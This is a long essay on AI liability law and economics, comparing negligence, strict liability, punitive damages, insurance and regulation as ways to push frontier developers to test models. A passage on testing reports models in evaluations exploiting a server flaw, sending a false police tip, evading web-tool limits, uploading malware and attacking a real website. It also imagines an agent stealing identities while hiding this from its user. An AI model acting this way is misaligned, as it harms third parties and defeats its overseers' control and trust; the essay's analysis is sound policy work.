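The comprehensive programme is easily the best for society. Under strict liability, the company would choose the basic one, with a total expected cost of $60 million. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the company a significant incentive to adopt the advanced or comprehensive one instead. That is right for the advanced programme if courts clearly require it, because $50 million is less than $60 million. But even with no precautions, the company expects to lose only 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million, so it won't spend $200 million on the comprehensive programme unless it has other reasons to fear bankruptcy or disgrace. Otherwise, only a rule imposed in advance or outside funding could get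 the company to adopt it.

### Weil's repairs to liability

Weil agrees that ordinary damages fail when a company can't pay, but would fix liability law instead of giving regulators the main role. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, in Noema, compares developing frontier AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, activities for which the law already imposes strict liability. Under strict liability, a court would not need to work out which tests a careful developer would have run. A developer that could pay damages would have a reason to run every test worth its cost, including tests that nobody outside the company had thought of.

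Weil also argues that negligence law can't deal with dangerous behaviour that scientists don't know how to predict or prevent, because no court could name the precaution the developer left out. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model may itself be careless. Pennsylvania's supreme court reasoned this way about medicines in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), holding that a company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan's reply seems right. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which a developer had defended itself by calling its model's dangerous behaviour unforeseeable.

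Ramakrishnan's stronger objection is that strict liability charges a developer for all the harm its model causes, while many of the benefits go to other people. An open-weight model that finds software flaws might help defenders more than attackers. Its developer would pay for the attacks but earn nothing for those it helped prevent, so it might not release the model. This is a good reason to fear that strict liability would lead to too few useful releases, but not that a developer that can pay would test too little.

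Weil proposes using punitive damages to address disasters that no company could pay for. These damages go beyond the victim's loss, and courts normally use them to punish outrageous conduct. Under Weil's proposal, when a model causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add a sum for the risk of the catastrophe, so the company would pay for that risk while it still had the money. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil says the goal is for developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

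For example, the company with $1.5 billion ignores $3.5 billion of the possible $5 billion harm, which at a 2% chance is $70 million of expected harm. Suppose the same flaw also has a 20% chance of causing a separate, smaller accident that does $10 million of damage. If a court adds $350 million in punitive damages for that accident, the company's expected costs rise by 20% of $350 million, which equals the $70 million it had ignored. If testing halves the chance of both accidents, then under strict liability the company expects to pay $102 million if it skips the testing and $71 million if it tests, so it tests.

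The weakness is that a company may be able to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose a $5 million filter stops all the small accidents and does nothing else. The company would install it, skip the testing and expect to pay only $35 million, while the chance of catastrophe stayed at 2%. Weil acknowledges this problem in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. The proposed answer is to make punitive damages depend heavily on how closely the two risks are linked, so that a court awards more when preventing the small accidents would also have made a catastrophe less likely.

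This makes the jury's task very hard, because it would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened and how far a given precaution would have reduced it. Weil hopes that technical safety researchers will help, but experts who could make such estimates for a jury could also make them for a regulator before the accident. The award in the example also raises a constitutional difficulty, because it is 35 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable.

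Weil's other fix, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is for legislatures to require insurance for both training and deploying advanced AI. The required cover would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, which describes a talk by Weil. An insurer covering the whole $5 billion would need about $100 million to insure the untested model and $50 million to insure the tested one. By spending $20 million on tests, the company would save $50 million on its premium.

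An insurer can offer that discount only if it can tell good testing from bad. Van der Merwe and colleagues report doubts about how well insurers monitor their customers. They also note that insurers usually cap payouts and may find AI catastrophes impossible to price because they have no precedent. Compulsory insurance could therefore work well for harms of a few billion dollars but fail for the largest ones. For nuclear power in the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined liability with mandatory insurance, but regulators also supervise the reactors.

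In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability has trouble with disasters whose harm can't be compensated and that are unlikely to give any warning, because there would be no small accidents for which a court could award punitive damages. Liability also handles races between labs badly, because if one lab's progress leads its rivals to hurry and take less care, courts can't sensibly make that lab pay for the harm its rivals do.

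### Gambling for survival

Even a company that was careful at first may become reckless once it has caused a disaster. Ramakrishnan calls this a "gamble for resurrection". Suppose the company with $1.5 billion has already done $5 billion of harm, and the trial is years away. It could rush out an untested model with a 30% chance of earning $10 billion and a 5% chance of causing a second disaster. If it is certain to lose the trial, it will lose everything by doing nothing. Rushing out the model gives it a chance to survive, and a second disaster wouldn't increase its losses because it was already going to lose all its money.

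Weil's punitive damages could make this worse, because a few awards of $350 million would bring the company to the edge of ruin much sooner. Compulsory insurance would help, since a company whose insurer pays its debts has no need to gamble. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence is also somewhat safer than strict liability here, because the company might still win its case, and a second reckless launch could turn the jury against it. A government bailout wouldn't remove the problem, because the executives who make the decisions would probably still lose their own money and status.

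Legislatures could also make those executives personally liable. One option Ramakrishnan lists is a law that would make officers and directors pay if their company caused a catastrophe without having hired competent, independent evaluators. Another would impose extra damages or personal liability if the company had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the catastrophe. These laws would give executives a reason to order more testing even when the company had little left to lose. But no executive could pay for a catastrophe either, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability would be enough, partly because liability can discourage companies from looking for risks.

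### Ordinary harm and extreme risk

Chen and Hua analyse a problem close to the one that Weil's punitive damages raise in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, a 2024 working paper later published in *The Economic Journal*. In their model, a company sells a partly autonomous product, such as a self-driving car, and chooses how much autonomy to give the AI and how much to spend on safety research. Mistakes by the AI or the human user can hurt other people. The AI also creates an extreme risk of harm too large for the company to bear full liability.

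Chen and Hua find that society can gain from making a company pay more for ordinary AI accidents than the harm they do. The higher payments discourage the company from giving the AI too much autonomy, and society can gain even if the company then does less safety research. If the research reduces the AI's risks in general, a well-designed liability rule can produce the best level of both autonomy and research. But if the company can aim its research at the extreme risk, no liability rule achieves this. In the published version, they add that regulations limiting the extreme risk "can perform better".

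Much of the testing of frontier models is specific in this way. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen reveals little about how it treats a suicidal user, and vice versa. Lawsuits over ordinary harms would therefore give developers little reason to test for help with pathogens. But the economic model offers only qualified support for regulating frontier AI. It was developed with products like self-driving cars in mind, and it finds that rules can do better than lawsuits if officials choose a sensible limit.

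### If a country could have only one

Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that if they had to choose between regulation and tort law for frontier AI, they would probably choose regulation. They saw tort law as a stopgap until good rules existed and a supplement afterwards. Weil replied with an article that gave tort law the central role.

For catastrophes, the economics supports van der Merwe and colleagues. The damage would exceed what any developer could pay, and even Weil's proposed fixes depend on small accidents happening first or on insurers accepting risks they may refuse. Their case for regulation is weaker for ordinary harms, where developers can pay and victims often know whom to sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues acknowledge that courts can respond to new technology without waiting for anyone to update a rule, and that companies may find it harder to influence courts in many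 states than one central agency. Relying on regulation alone would also require new rules for harms that state frontier AI laws omit, including the kind the Raines are suing over.

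## Does the threat of lawsuits make developers test more or less?

Economic comparisons of lawsuits and rules often assume that a company knows how dangerous its product is. An AI developer may not know until it tests, and if it finds a danger, an injured person's lawyer can later show the results to a jury. Lawsuits therefore give developers both a reason to test and a reason not to, and which is stronger depends largely on whether victims could win without the developer's test results.

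### Reasons to test

Under *Borel* and the Restatement, a developer that skips reasonable testing is responsible for the dangers that testing would have revealed, so it should gain nothing by not testing. Skipping a test also looks bad to jurors, who decide whether the company was careless and how much to award for pain and suffering. A company that did test can use its record as a defence. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI says it did "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health" before releasing GPT-4o, and that the model passed.

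Discovery adds to the pressure to test, because a company that is sued has to hand over emails and schedules that show if its testing was weak. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, who found that private lawyers' investigations helped start some car recalls. Other researchers have found that the damage a lawsuit does to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it might lose. Negligence suits expose more about what went wrong than strict liability suits do, because the victim's lawyers have to find out what the company failed to do.

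*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that careful developers should document their safety work because this will reduce their liability. It cites research on nuclear security by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, lawyers and insurers and found that records of good governance can significantly reduce an operator's exposure to liability. But that research concerns a company's general procedures. Minutes of managers' monthly safety reviews will probably help in court whatever happens, whereas a report that a model helped testers plan an attack will help only if the company then dealt with the problem.

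### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan argues that companies already have commercial reasons to avoid investigating their products, since bad results attract scrutiny, and that lawsuits strengthen those reasons. Test results may help victims prove that the product caused their injuries. They may also show that the company knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages as well as compensation. A company that finds a worrying result may therefore be reluctant to study it further or tell anyone. A seller that learns of a serious danger may also have a duty to warn its customers.

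OpenAI's experience shows how lawsuits can discourage a developer from looking for problems. The Raines are using the low score it published for GPT-4o in longer conversations, and the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can use its decision to ban the shooter's account. If OpenAI had never monitored its users, the plaintiffs would have had to argue that it should have, which would be harder because tort law seldom requires sellers to watch their products constantly after sale. Developers therefore probably have a stronger incentive to avoid monitoring after release than to avoid testing before it.

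The problem is common to dangerous products, but Ramakrishnan considers it especially serious for AI. Makers of cars and chemicals also face regulators who can demand tests or open investigations, which partly offsets their incentive to avoid bad news. Ramakrishnan wrote that AI developers faced no such regulators. That is less true now that the European Commission can enforce the AI Act, but the American state laws still let developers choose their tests.

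Society also depends on AI developers to find the dangers, because they have so much of the expertise and the newest technology. Researchers don't yet understand some of the worst risks well, such as models escaping human control or helping someone make a biological weapon. Borel's lawyers could rely on decades of published research about asbestos, but outsiders can't do comparable research on a model that its developer uses only internally. Many people at AI companies care about safety. Ramakrishnan accepts that self-interest isn't their only motive, but thinks it unwise to assume they are much more selfless than other manufacturers.

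In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the law professor Wendy Wagner made a similar argument about chemicals. To win a lawsuit, someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical has to present research showing that the chemical can cause the disease. If neither the manufacturer nor anyone else has done that research, the claim fails. Wagner calls this "immunity for ignorance". The rule in *Borel* doesn't solve the problem, because it makes a company responsible for what it should have known but still requires the plaintiff to prove that the product caused the illness.

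Wagner describes a "penalty for knowledge" alongside this immunity. Research doesn't reliably earn a company the defence that nobody could have discovered a risk, because some states don't recognise that defence and victims can usually choose where to sue. Even where the defence exists, a jury may decide that a good research programme fell slightly short. The company then loses its protection, and the victim can use the company's own research against it.

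Wagner limits this argument to harms that appear late and could have many causes. Victims can prove causation more easily if the injury follows immediately, or if the illness is so distinctive that doctors can trace it to one substance.

### When a free test costs too much

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a flaw that would cause $100 million of harm. A test costs $500,000 and has a 60% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. If the test finds it, the developer could halve the harm with a free repair. The test therefore has a 3% chance of preventing $50 million of harm, an expected benefit of $1.5 million, or three times what the test costs.

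Now suppose that victims would win 90% of the time if they could show the jury that the developer had found the flaw, but only 20% of the time otherwise. A developer that skips the test expects to pay 20% of $5 million, or $1 million. If it tests, it expects to pay $1.35 million in damages for flaws it finds and $400,000 for flaws it misses. The price of the test brings the total to $2.25 million. The developer would skip the test even if it were free, because testing raises its expected damages from $1 million to $1.75 million.

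| Situation | Expected cost if it skips | Expected cost if it tests | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims need the test results, and the repair halves the harm | $1 million | $2.25 million | Skips |
| Victims need the test results, and the repair prevents all the harm | $1 million | $0.9 million | Tests |
| Victims win 90% of the time either way, and the repair halves the harm | $4.5 million | $3.65 million | Tests |

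Punitive damages for known dangers would make a developer that is already reluctant to test even less willing to do so. Another developer tests because finding a flaw and fully repairing it leaves nobody with a reason to sue. A third tests because it will probably lose in court whether or not it has looked for the flaw.

Injuries from chatbots are often closest to the third row, because the conversations show what the chatbot wrote. The threat of lawsuits should generally make developers test more for harms like these. Gradual harms, such as a decline in users' mental health over several years, are closer to the first row, because many other things in each victim's life could have caused them.

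Criminal misuse can also fall in the first row, especially if the developer releases the model's weights. Ramakrishnan points out that victims of a cyberattack will often find it hard to prove that the attacker used a particular open-weight model. With a hosted model, the developer's records might prove it. A developer could therefore reduce its chance of losing a lawsuit by releasing the weights, even though this makes misuse easier.

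### Would strict liability solve the problem?

Strict liability may seem to remove the advantage of ignorance, since the developer must pay for harm whether or not it knew of the risk. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarise two 1992 papers, one by Shavell and the other by Louis Kaplow and Shavell, which both found that strict liability leads companies to do the right amount of research.

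Shavell found that under negligence, a company's incentive to gather information depends on how courts define the rule. If a court asks only whether the company acted reasonably given what it actually knew, the company may refuse even free information. The company has more reason to look if the court asks what it should have known. Kaplow and Shavell found that negligence could also lead to too much research, because a company that learns how to meet the standard escapes all liability.

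Wagner objects that Shavell's result for strict liability assumes that victims can get the evidence they need some other way. The first developer in the table, for example, would refuse the test even under strict liability, because victims who can't prove that a product injured them lose under either rule.

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability could make the problem worse. A victim who no longer has to prove carelessness benefits more from proof of causation, so a company has more to lose by creating that proof. Under negligence, but not under strict liability, a developer that chooses a riskier release method to avoid leaving evidence also increases its chance of being found liable for carelessness. Juries could also still use evidence of what the company knew to award punitive damages or compensation for pain and suffering. Legislatures could abolish those awards, but Ramakrishnan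 thinks that would do too much harm, because the remaining damages often deter too little.

Insurance can also discourage people from finding out how risky their activities are. In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model, someone who doesn't know whether an activity is dangerous can buy insurance at a price based on the average risk. Finding out could raise or lower the premium, and a cautious person may prefer not to take that gamble even if the information is free. This can happen under both negligence and strict liability. A large developer may worry less about such gambles than an individual would, but the same problem could arise under Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance. Insurers might have to require tests as a condition of cover, because a developer that expects bad results may not test voluntarily.

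### Geistfeld's "perfection tax"

Mark Geistfeld, a New York University law professor who is drafting the American Law Institute's work on civil liability for AI, argued in July 2026 that one reading of strict liability would penalise developers for installing safeguards. The current Restatement treats a malfunction, like a manufacturing defect, as a departure from the product's intended design. Geistfeld thinks this approach works for physical goods but not for AI safeguards.

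A carmaker designs an airbag to inflate when its sensors detect certain physical conditions. An airbag that meets that specification has worked as intended, even if a passenger is still hurt. An AI developer may instead give a safeguard a goal, such as "filter harmful content". The intended design is then the safe result, and every harmful message that gets past the filter departs from that design. The developer would be strictly liable for each failure, however carefully it had built and tested the filter, a burden Geistfeld calls a "perfection tax".

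Geistfeld would correct it by returning to what he sees as the original meaning of section 402A, the strict liability rule in the previous Restatement. He reads that rule as a kind of warranty against malfunctions that frustrate consumers' expectations. A court would ask whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. Consumers who get an adequate warning don't expect a filter to catch everything, so a single failure wouldn't automatically make the developer liable.

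This approach could give developers a new reason to test. A developer that knows its filter misses 3% of dangerous requests can give customers a more accurate warning than one that hasn't measured the failure rate. But the warning wouldn't reach people who aren't customers, such as a stranger whose computer is wrecked by a worm. Developers might also try to lower everyone's expectations instead of improving their filters, much as they can satisfy state laws by promising fewer tests.

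Courts may not impose the tax. Ramakrishnan notes that lawyers generally understand a manufacturing defect as a flaw in one item, such as a badly assembled car, not one shared by the whole product line. A court that followed this view would probably treat a filter's weakness as a question of design. The developer's care would then matter, so good testing could help its defence.

### What the evidence shows

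The best evidence of widespread ignorance comes from chemicals. Wagner relies on a 1984 study by the US National Research Council, which estimated that there was no toxicity information for about 80% of the 48,523 industrial and other chemicals that were largely free of testing requirements. The figure was 38% for pesticides and their ingredients, and 25% for drugs and their ingredients, many of which needed testing before sale.

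These figures are good evidence that compulsory testing produces more information, but much weaker evidence that lawsuits reduce testing, because drug makers also face lawsuits. Chemical companies had other reasons to avoid research. Wagner reports that testing whether one chemical could cause cancer cost $2 million to $4 million in the mid-1990s. Customers tended to assume that products were safe, so they had little reason to pay more for a tested one.

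Wagner also studied 43 chemicals about which little was known, comparing the number of patents that mentioned each one with the number of long-term animal studies. If companies did more safety research on the chemicals they invested more in, the two numbers should have risen together. The correlation was only 0.09, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Patents correlated moderately, at 0.6, with studies of disease in groups of people, but academics seem to have done most of the human research. Authors at universities or research institutions wrote 95% of the 195 human studies whose authorship Wagner could check.

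The study has serious limits. Wagner didn't choose the chemicals at random, and couldn't count research that companies kept secret or tell how much of the academic research companies had funded. Wagner also acknowledged that there was no way to prove that tort law had caused the ignorance, and concluded only that tort law was not encouraging research.

Companies can keep evidence from victims by controlling research as well as by remaining ignorant. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2024) describes companies, particularly in biomedicine, that postponed or reduced their liability by controlling the research on their products. This supports the view that companies respond to how evidence could affect them in court, but it also suggests that the number of tests they run may not show how much they are hiding.

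The asbestos litigation partly supports both sides. The manufacturers' failure to test didn't protect them from liability in *Borel*, and by 1987 victims had filed an estimated 33,000 to 50,000 cases against asbestos producers. But these suits came decades after the first warnings in medical journals, and Borel could prove his case because other people had done the research. Courts can therefore punish manufacturers for failing to test, but the punishment may come too late to prevent the harm.

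There is even less evidence about AI developers. No court has decided whether OpenAI cut short its testing of GPT-4o. The Raines say it did so because it was racing Google, which would be evidence that competition reduces testing, not that OpenAI feared what a jury might learn. OpenAI also published the longer-conversation results, which is some evidence against the strongest version of Ramakrishnan's argument, although it may be less willing to publish such results now that plaintiffs are using them.

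In theory, the threat of lawsuits gives developers an incentive to avoid evidence. That effect is plausible for chemicals, but nobody has measured it for AI testing. A useful study would compare similar developers before and after a change in their liability, counting the tests they ran internally as well as those they published.

### Regulation can reward ignorance too

A regulator can create the same problem by requiring companies to disclose what they know without requiring them to find out. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyses companies that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, a company can publish good news and keep quiet about bad news. If disclosure is compulsory, the company can't hide bad results, so it gains less from research and does less of it. Either policy can be better for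 society, depending on whether the extra research under voluntary disclosure is worth more than the bad news that companies would hide.

Polinsky and Shavell reach essentially the same conclusion if companies are liable for negligence. Under strict liability, whether disclosure is voluntary or compulsory makes no difference in their model, because customers know they will receive full compensation and so don't need to worry about the danger. That result is less comforting for AI, since many victims would be strangers rather than customers, and a catastrophe could leave them without full compensation.

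American chemical regulation had this problem. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, companies had to give the Environmental Protection Agency any safety results they had for a new chemical, but usually didn't have to produce any. Wagner cites a 1983 study in which only about 17% of companies' notices to the agency contained information on long-term safety. A company that reported a worrying result might face demands for more tests or long proceedings, while one that had never tested the chemical could often avoid both. Wagner (2004) found the same fault in environmental laws in general.

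California's frontier AI law has a similar weakness. Large developers must publish their results but choose their own tests, so they have a reason to skip tests that might embarrass them. The EU's AI Act has less of this problem because it requires evaluations as well as reports.

Polinsky and Shavell note that compulsory disclosure would not discourage research if the government could perfectly control how much research companies did. In practice, regulators specify only some of the useful tests. US rules required bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, for example, but not with a heavier one. Officials also need to check that companies take the required work seriously. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, nuclear companies and officials in Japan complied with formal procedures while engaging in "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable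 facts.

Incident reporting raises the same difficulty after release. The EU Code's two-day deadline for the most urgent reports starts only when a developer learns that its model was involved, which may never happen if it monitors the model badly. One answer is to extend reporting duties to incidents that a developer should have known about. A developer whose own filters had flagged hundreds of similar attacks could not then claim ignorance because nobody had read the alerts. Ramakrishnan suggests a related rule for lawsuits, making developers pay extra damages if they had not taken reasonable measures to discover a harmful incident.

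A should-have-known rule would remove ignorance as a legal excuse, but officials would still have to discover the incident themselves and show that a reasonable developer would have noticed it. After a disaster, a faint warning can look obvious, so developers might protect themselves by reporting every odd event, which would make the serious ones harder to find. The rule would work better if regulators also set minimum standards for monitoring, such as how quickly staff must review an alert. Those standards would have to differ for open-weight models, whose developers often can't see how people use them.

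Courts could also enforce a duty to test before anyone is hurt. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* proposes that a company's failure to test a chemical should count as a public nuisance, a wrong against the community. Plaintiffs would not have to prove a physical injury, so their claims would no longer fail because the research was missing. A similar rule for AI would let a court order a test while the results could still prevent harm, but the judge would have to decide which test to order.

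## Who can judge whether a frontier model was tested well enough?

A judge who orders a developer to run another test, or an official who writes a testing rule, has to know which tests are worth running. Specialists can give only limited help, because they can't yet measure much of what a good test should reveal.

### Why specialists find it hard

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, gives each model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and works out how long each task would take a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

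The full title of that report adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One difficulty is that there are few hard tasks to test models on. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. Longer tasks narrow such ranges but are expensive to prepare. According to the essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million.

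The results also depend heavily on which tasks the evaluators choose. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) identifies this choice as the most important source of uncertainty. When METR revised its tasks and moved to new testing software in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models had not changed. The units can also mislead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI models have almost as much trouble with two-minute tasks as with thirty-minute ones, so progressing from three minutes to thirty is much easier than progressing from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

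Trends are more reliable than individual scores. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time of models' time horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error could shift a single model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A regulator could therefore use these measurements to see that models are improving fast, but would struggle to prove that a particular model had exceeded a threshold. If a law required extra tests above a time horizon of four hours, Opus 4.5's estimate would be over the limit, but the low end of its range would be under three hours.

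Work that calls for judgment is even harder to score. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a new METR task in which models had to design AI evaluations. METR's researchers graded the designs themselves and considered none useful. Such a task has no answer key, so the score depends on who grades it. The same is true of many safety questions, such as whether a chatbot responded well to a suicidal teenager.

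Testing can also cause harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what its model Claude did on real websites, some run by American government agencies. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form and got around a token or fee requirement for access to data. It also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. Fortune reported that one form Claude submitted was a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder.

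*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This makes the tests safer but less informative about how Claude behaves on the open web. Anyone judging a developer's testing has to weigh realism against containment, and may find the developer careless about either.

More serious incidents occurred earlier in the year in evaluations built by an outside partner. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. One model uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Evidently, outside evaluators can make dangerous mistakes too. Anthropic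 traced the incidents by searching its own records, which no court or agency would have had readily available.

### What courts do well

Discovery gives a plaintiff test results that a developer would rather keep private, and a judge can let the plaintiff's experts read trade secrets under a confidentiality order. The judge also decides how much the public may see, as Judge Corley did with the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations.

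Courts also work on a smaller problem than regulators do. A testing rule has to suit every model it covers. The jury in the Raines' case would consider one teenager's conversations and GPT-4o's test record, and would not have to decide whether the model was safe in general.

Weil (2025) adds in *The case for AI liability* that lawsuits can work even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is, because a court can wait until somebody is hurt and then make the developer pay. Legislators need some agreement on the risk before they can write a rule, and Weil thinks the political process tends to amplify disputes like the one between experts who expect a catastrophe soon and those who think the fear is overblown. An agency that approves products has to separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones while experts are still arguing.

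This argument is much stronger for strict liability than for negligence, where the jury must also decide which precautions were worth taking. Under negligence, the disagreement about risk moves from legislators to jurors. Weil expects courts to cope by asking narrow questions. When someone driving an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court considers whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil predicts that in an AI case, a court would consider whether the company followed well-established safety practices, but not whether anyone should have built such a model. That would make the jury's job easier, but it would leave out the decision to build the model, which may be the developer's most important one.

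Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, argued that judges and state governments lack the technical expertise to enforce AI liability consistently. Weil replied that liability relies on the developers' expertise, since they choose the precautions and pay for their mistakes. This is right about strict liability, but in a negligence case, people outside the company have to evaluate its choices.

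### Where courts struggle

By early December 2026, more than two and a half years after OpenAI released GPT-4o, no court had decided whether OpenAI had tested the model adequately. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double ten times during a three-year lawsuit, a thousandfold increase. A verdict about single-prompt tests of a chatbot would then give little direct guidance on testing an agent that works alone for days. The court's reasoning might remain useful for longer, since a ruling that developers must test models in the conditions in which people use them would also apply to agents.

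Jurors also judge a developer's testing after learning what went wrong. Choi (2024) observes in *AI Malpractice* that jurors find fault too easily when doctors lose patients or lawyers lose cases, even though some bad outcomes are statistically inevitable. The danger is at least as great with frontier models, because a developer could have run thousands of different tests and the plaintiff's lawyer has to point to only one that would have caught the flaw.

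Different juries may also reach different conclusions about the same model. Weil responds that the basic elements of negligence are much the same in every state, and that strict liability has no testing requirements that could conflict. But juries can apply "reasonable care" very differently. Inconsistency is probably less of a problem for testing than for product design, because a developer that does enough testing to satisfy the strictest jury will usually satisfy the others. It would still pay for tests that most juries consider unnecessary.

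The most serious obstacle may be a lack of usable expert testimony. The radio host who sued OpenAI for defamation lost partly because he had no evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done. Even when a party finds an expert, the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993) requires federal judges to check that the expert's methods are reliable, and many states have similar rules. Judges may consider a method's error rate, whether other scientists have reviewed it and whether the field accepts it. Many evaluations of frontier models are too new to do well on these criteria. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, points out that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, acknowledges in its own risk framework a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". And many of the people who know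 the models best work for the developers or depend on them for access.

Judges can appoint neutral experts. In the litigation over silicone breast implants, Judge Sam Pointer appointed a panel of four scientists in 1996 to review the evidence that implants caused disease. A similar panel would help a court get expert, independent advice, but Pointer's took about two years to report. In that time, most frontier developers would have replaced a disputed model several times.

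### Should courts defer to the profession?

Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, compares AI developers with doctors and lawyers. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury may find that a whole industry was careless, as Judge Hand did with the tugboats. In a malpractice case, the jury decides only whether the professional departed from customary practice. The Washington court that required glaucoma tests in *Helling v. Carey* refused to defer to custom in this way.

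Under the malpractice rule, expert witnesses usually have to establish the profession's custom. A doctor who follows a recognised minority school of thought isn't negligent merely because most colleagues disagree. Many states also require a member of the profession to sign a certificate of merit before a suit can proceed. Choi stresses that the malpractice standard isn't necessarily lower than reasonable care, because a profession may expect more of its members than a jury would.

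According to Choi, courts should defer to custom when three conditions hold:

- The work requires a lot of judgment because the science is uncertain.
- Bad outcomes are unavoidable because of that uncertainty.
- Society needs the service even though it sometimes goes wrong.

In *AI Malpractice*, Choi doubted that AI development met all of these, because AI was not yet essential and developers' methods were similar enough that experts might come to agree on standards. Choi therefore favoured strict liability in the near term. Later, courts could apply the malpractice rule where experts still had to exercise discretion, and reasonable care where they had agreed on a baseline. The *Negligence Liability* essay is more favourable to the comparison, suggesting that customary care is arguably a better fit while practices are changing quickly.

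One benefit is that AI experts would have to explain in court what developers normally do, which would make good practice easier to see. Choi also notes that courts could still punish obviously unacceptable conduct without expert evidence. But the comparison with medicine has a serious weakness for testing. Medicine has many practitioners, most of whom don't compete with the defendant, whereas the custom in frontier AI would be whatever a handful of rivals did under commercial pressure. Choi acknowledges that a "conspiracy of silence" can protect bad professionals, and that risk is greater if the witnesses own shares in the companies. A developer that tested very little might even claim to follow a minority school of thought.

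Custom is more useful as a minimum. A developer that skips an evaluation all its competitors run should have to give a good reason.

### When misbehaviour is evidence enough

Ramakrishnan would let victims reach a jury when a model plainly misbehaves, without having to identify the evaluation that the developer left out. Product liability law has a similar malfunction doctrine for cases where nobody can identify the exact fault. If the steering of a nearly new car fails on a straight road and nothing else explains it, a jury may infer that the car was defective.

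Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable online business, and the agent decides to steal people's identities with fraudulent emails, hiding this from the user. Weil, who helped design Rhode Island bill SB 358, uses this example to defend it. Under existing law, Weil argues, a victim would have to prove that a specific precaution would have prevented the theft, and that may be impossible. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the victim showed that the agent's conduct would have been a legal wrong had a person done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. Ramakrishnan's version is milder because it only gets the victim's case to a jury, which could still find that the developer had been careful.

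This approach makes good use of jurors, who can recognise theft without knowing anything about benchmarks. It is less useful for judging how well a developer tested. Suppose a well-tested model does something seriously wrong once in ten million conversations, and a poorly tested one does so once in a million. If people have a billion conversations a week with each, the first fails 100 times a week and the second 1,000 times. Both will harm people, and a victim can't tell from a single incident whether the developer was careless. The victim would need to know the failure rate, which can't be calculated without the developer's records.

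The doctrine also fits criminal misuse poorly. A model that writes a computer worm at a criminal's request has done what its user wanted, so the plaintiff would have to argue that the safeguards malfunctioned. If every safeguard failure counted as a malfunction, the developer would face something close to Geistfeld's "perfection tax".

### Agencies in principle and in practice

An agency can keep specialist staff, examine developers continuously and apply the same requirements to all of them. The EU's AI Office comes closest to this. How well an agency uses these advantages depends on its staff, speed and political support.

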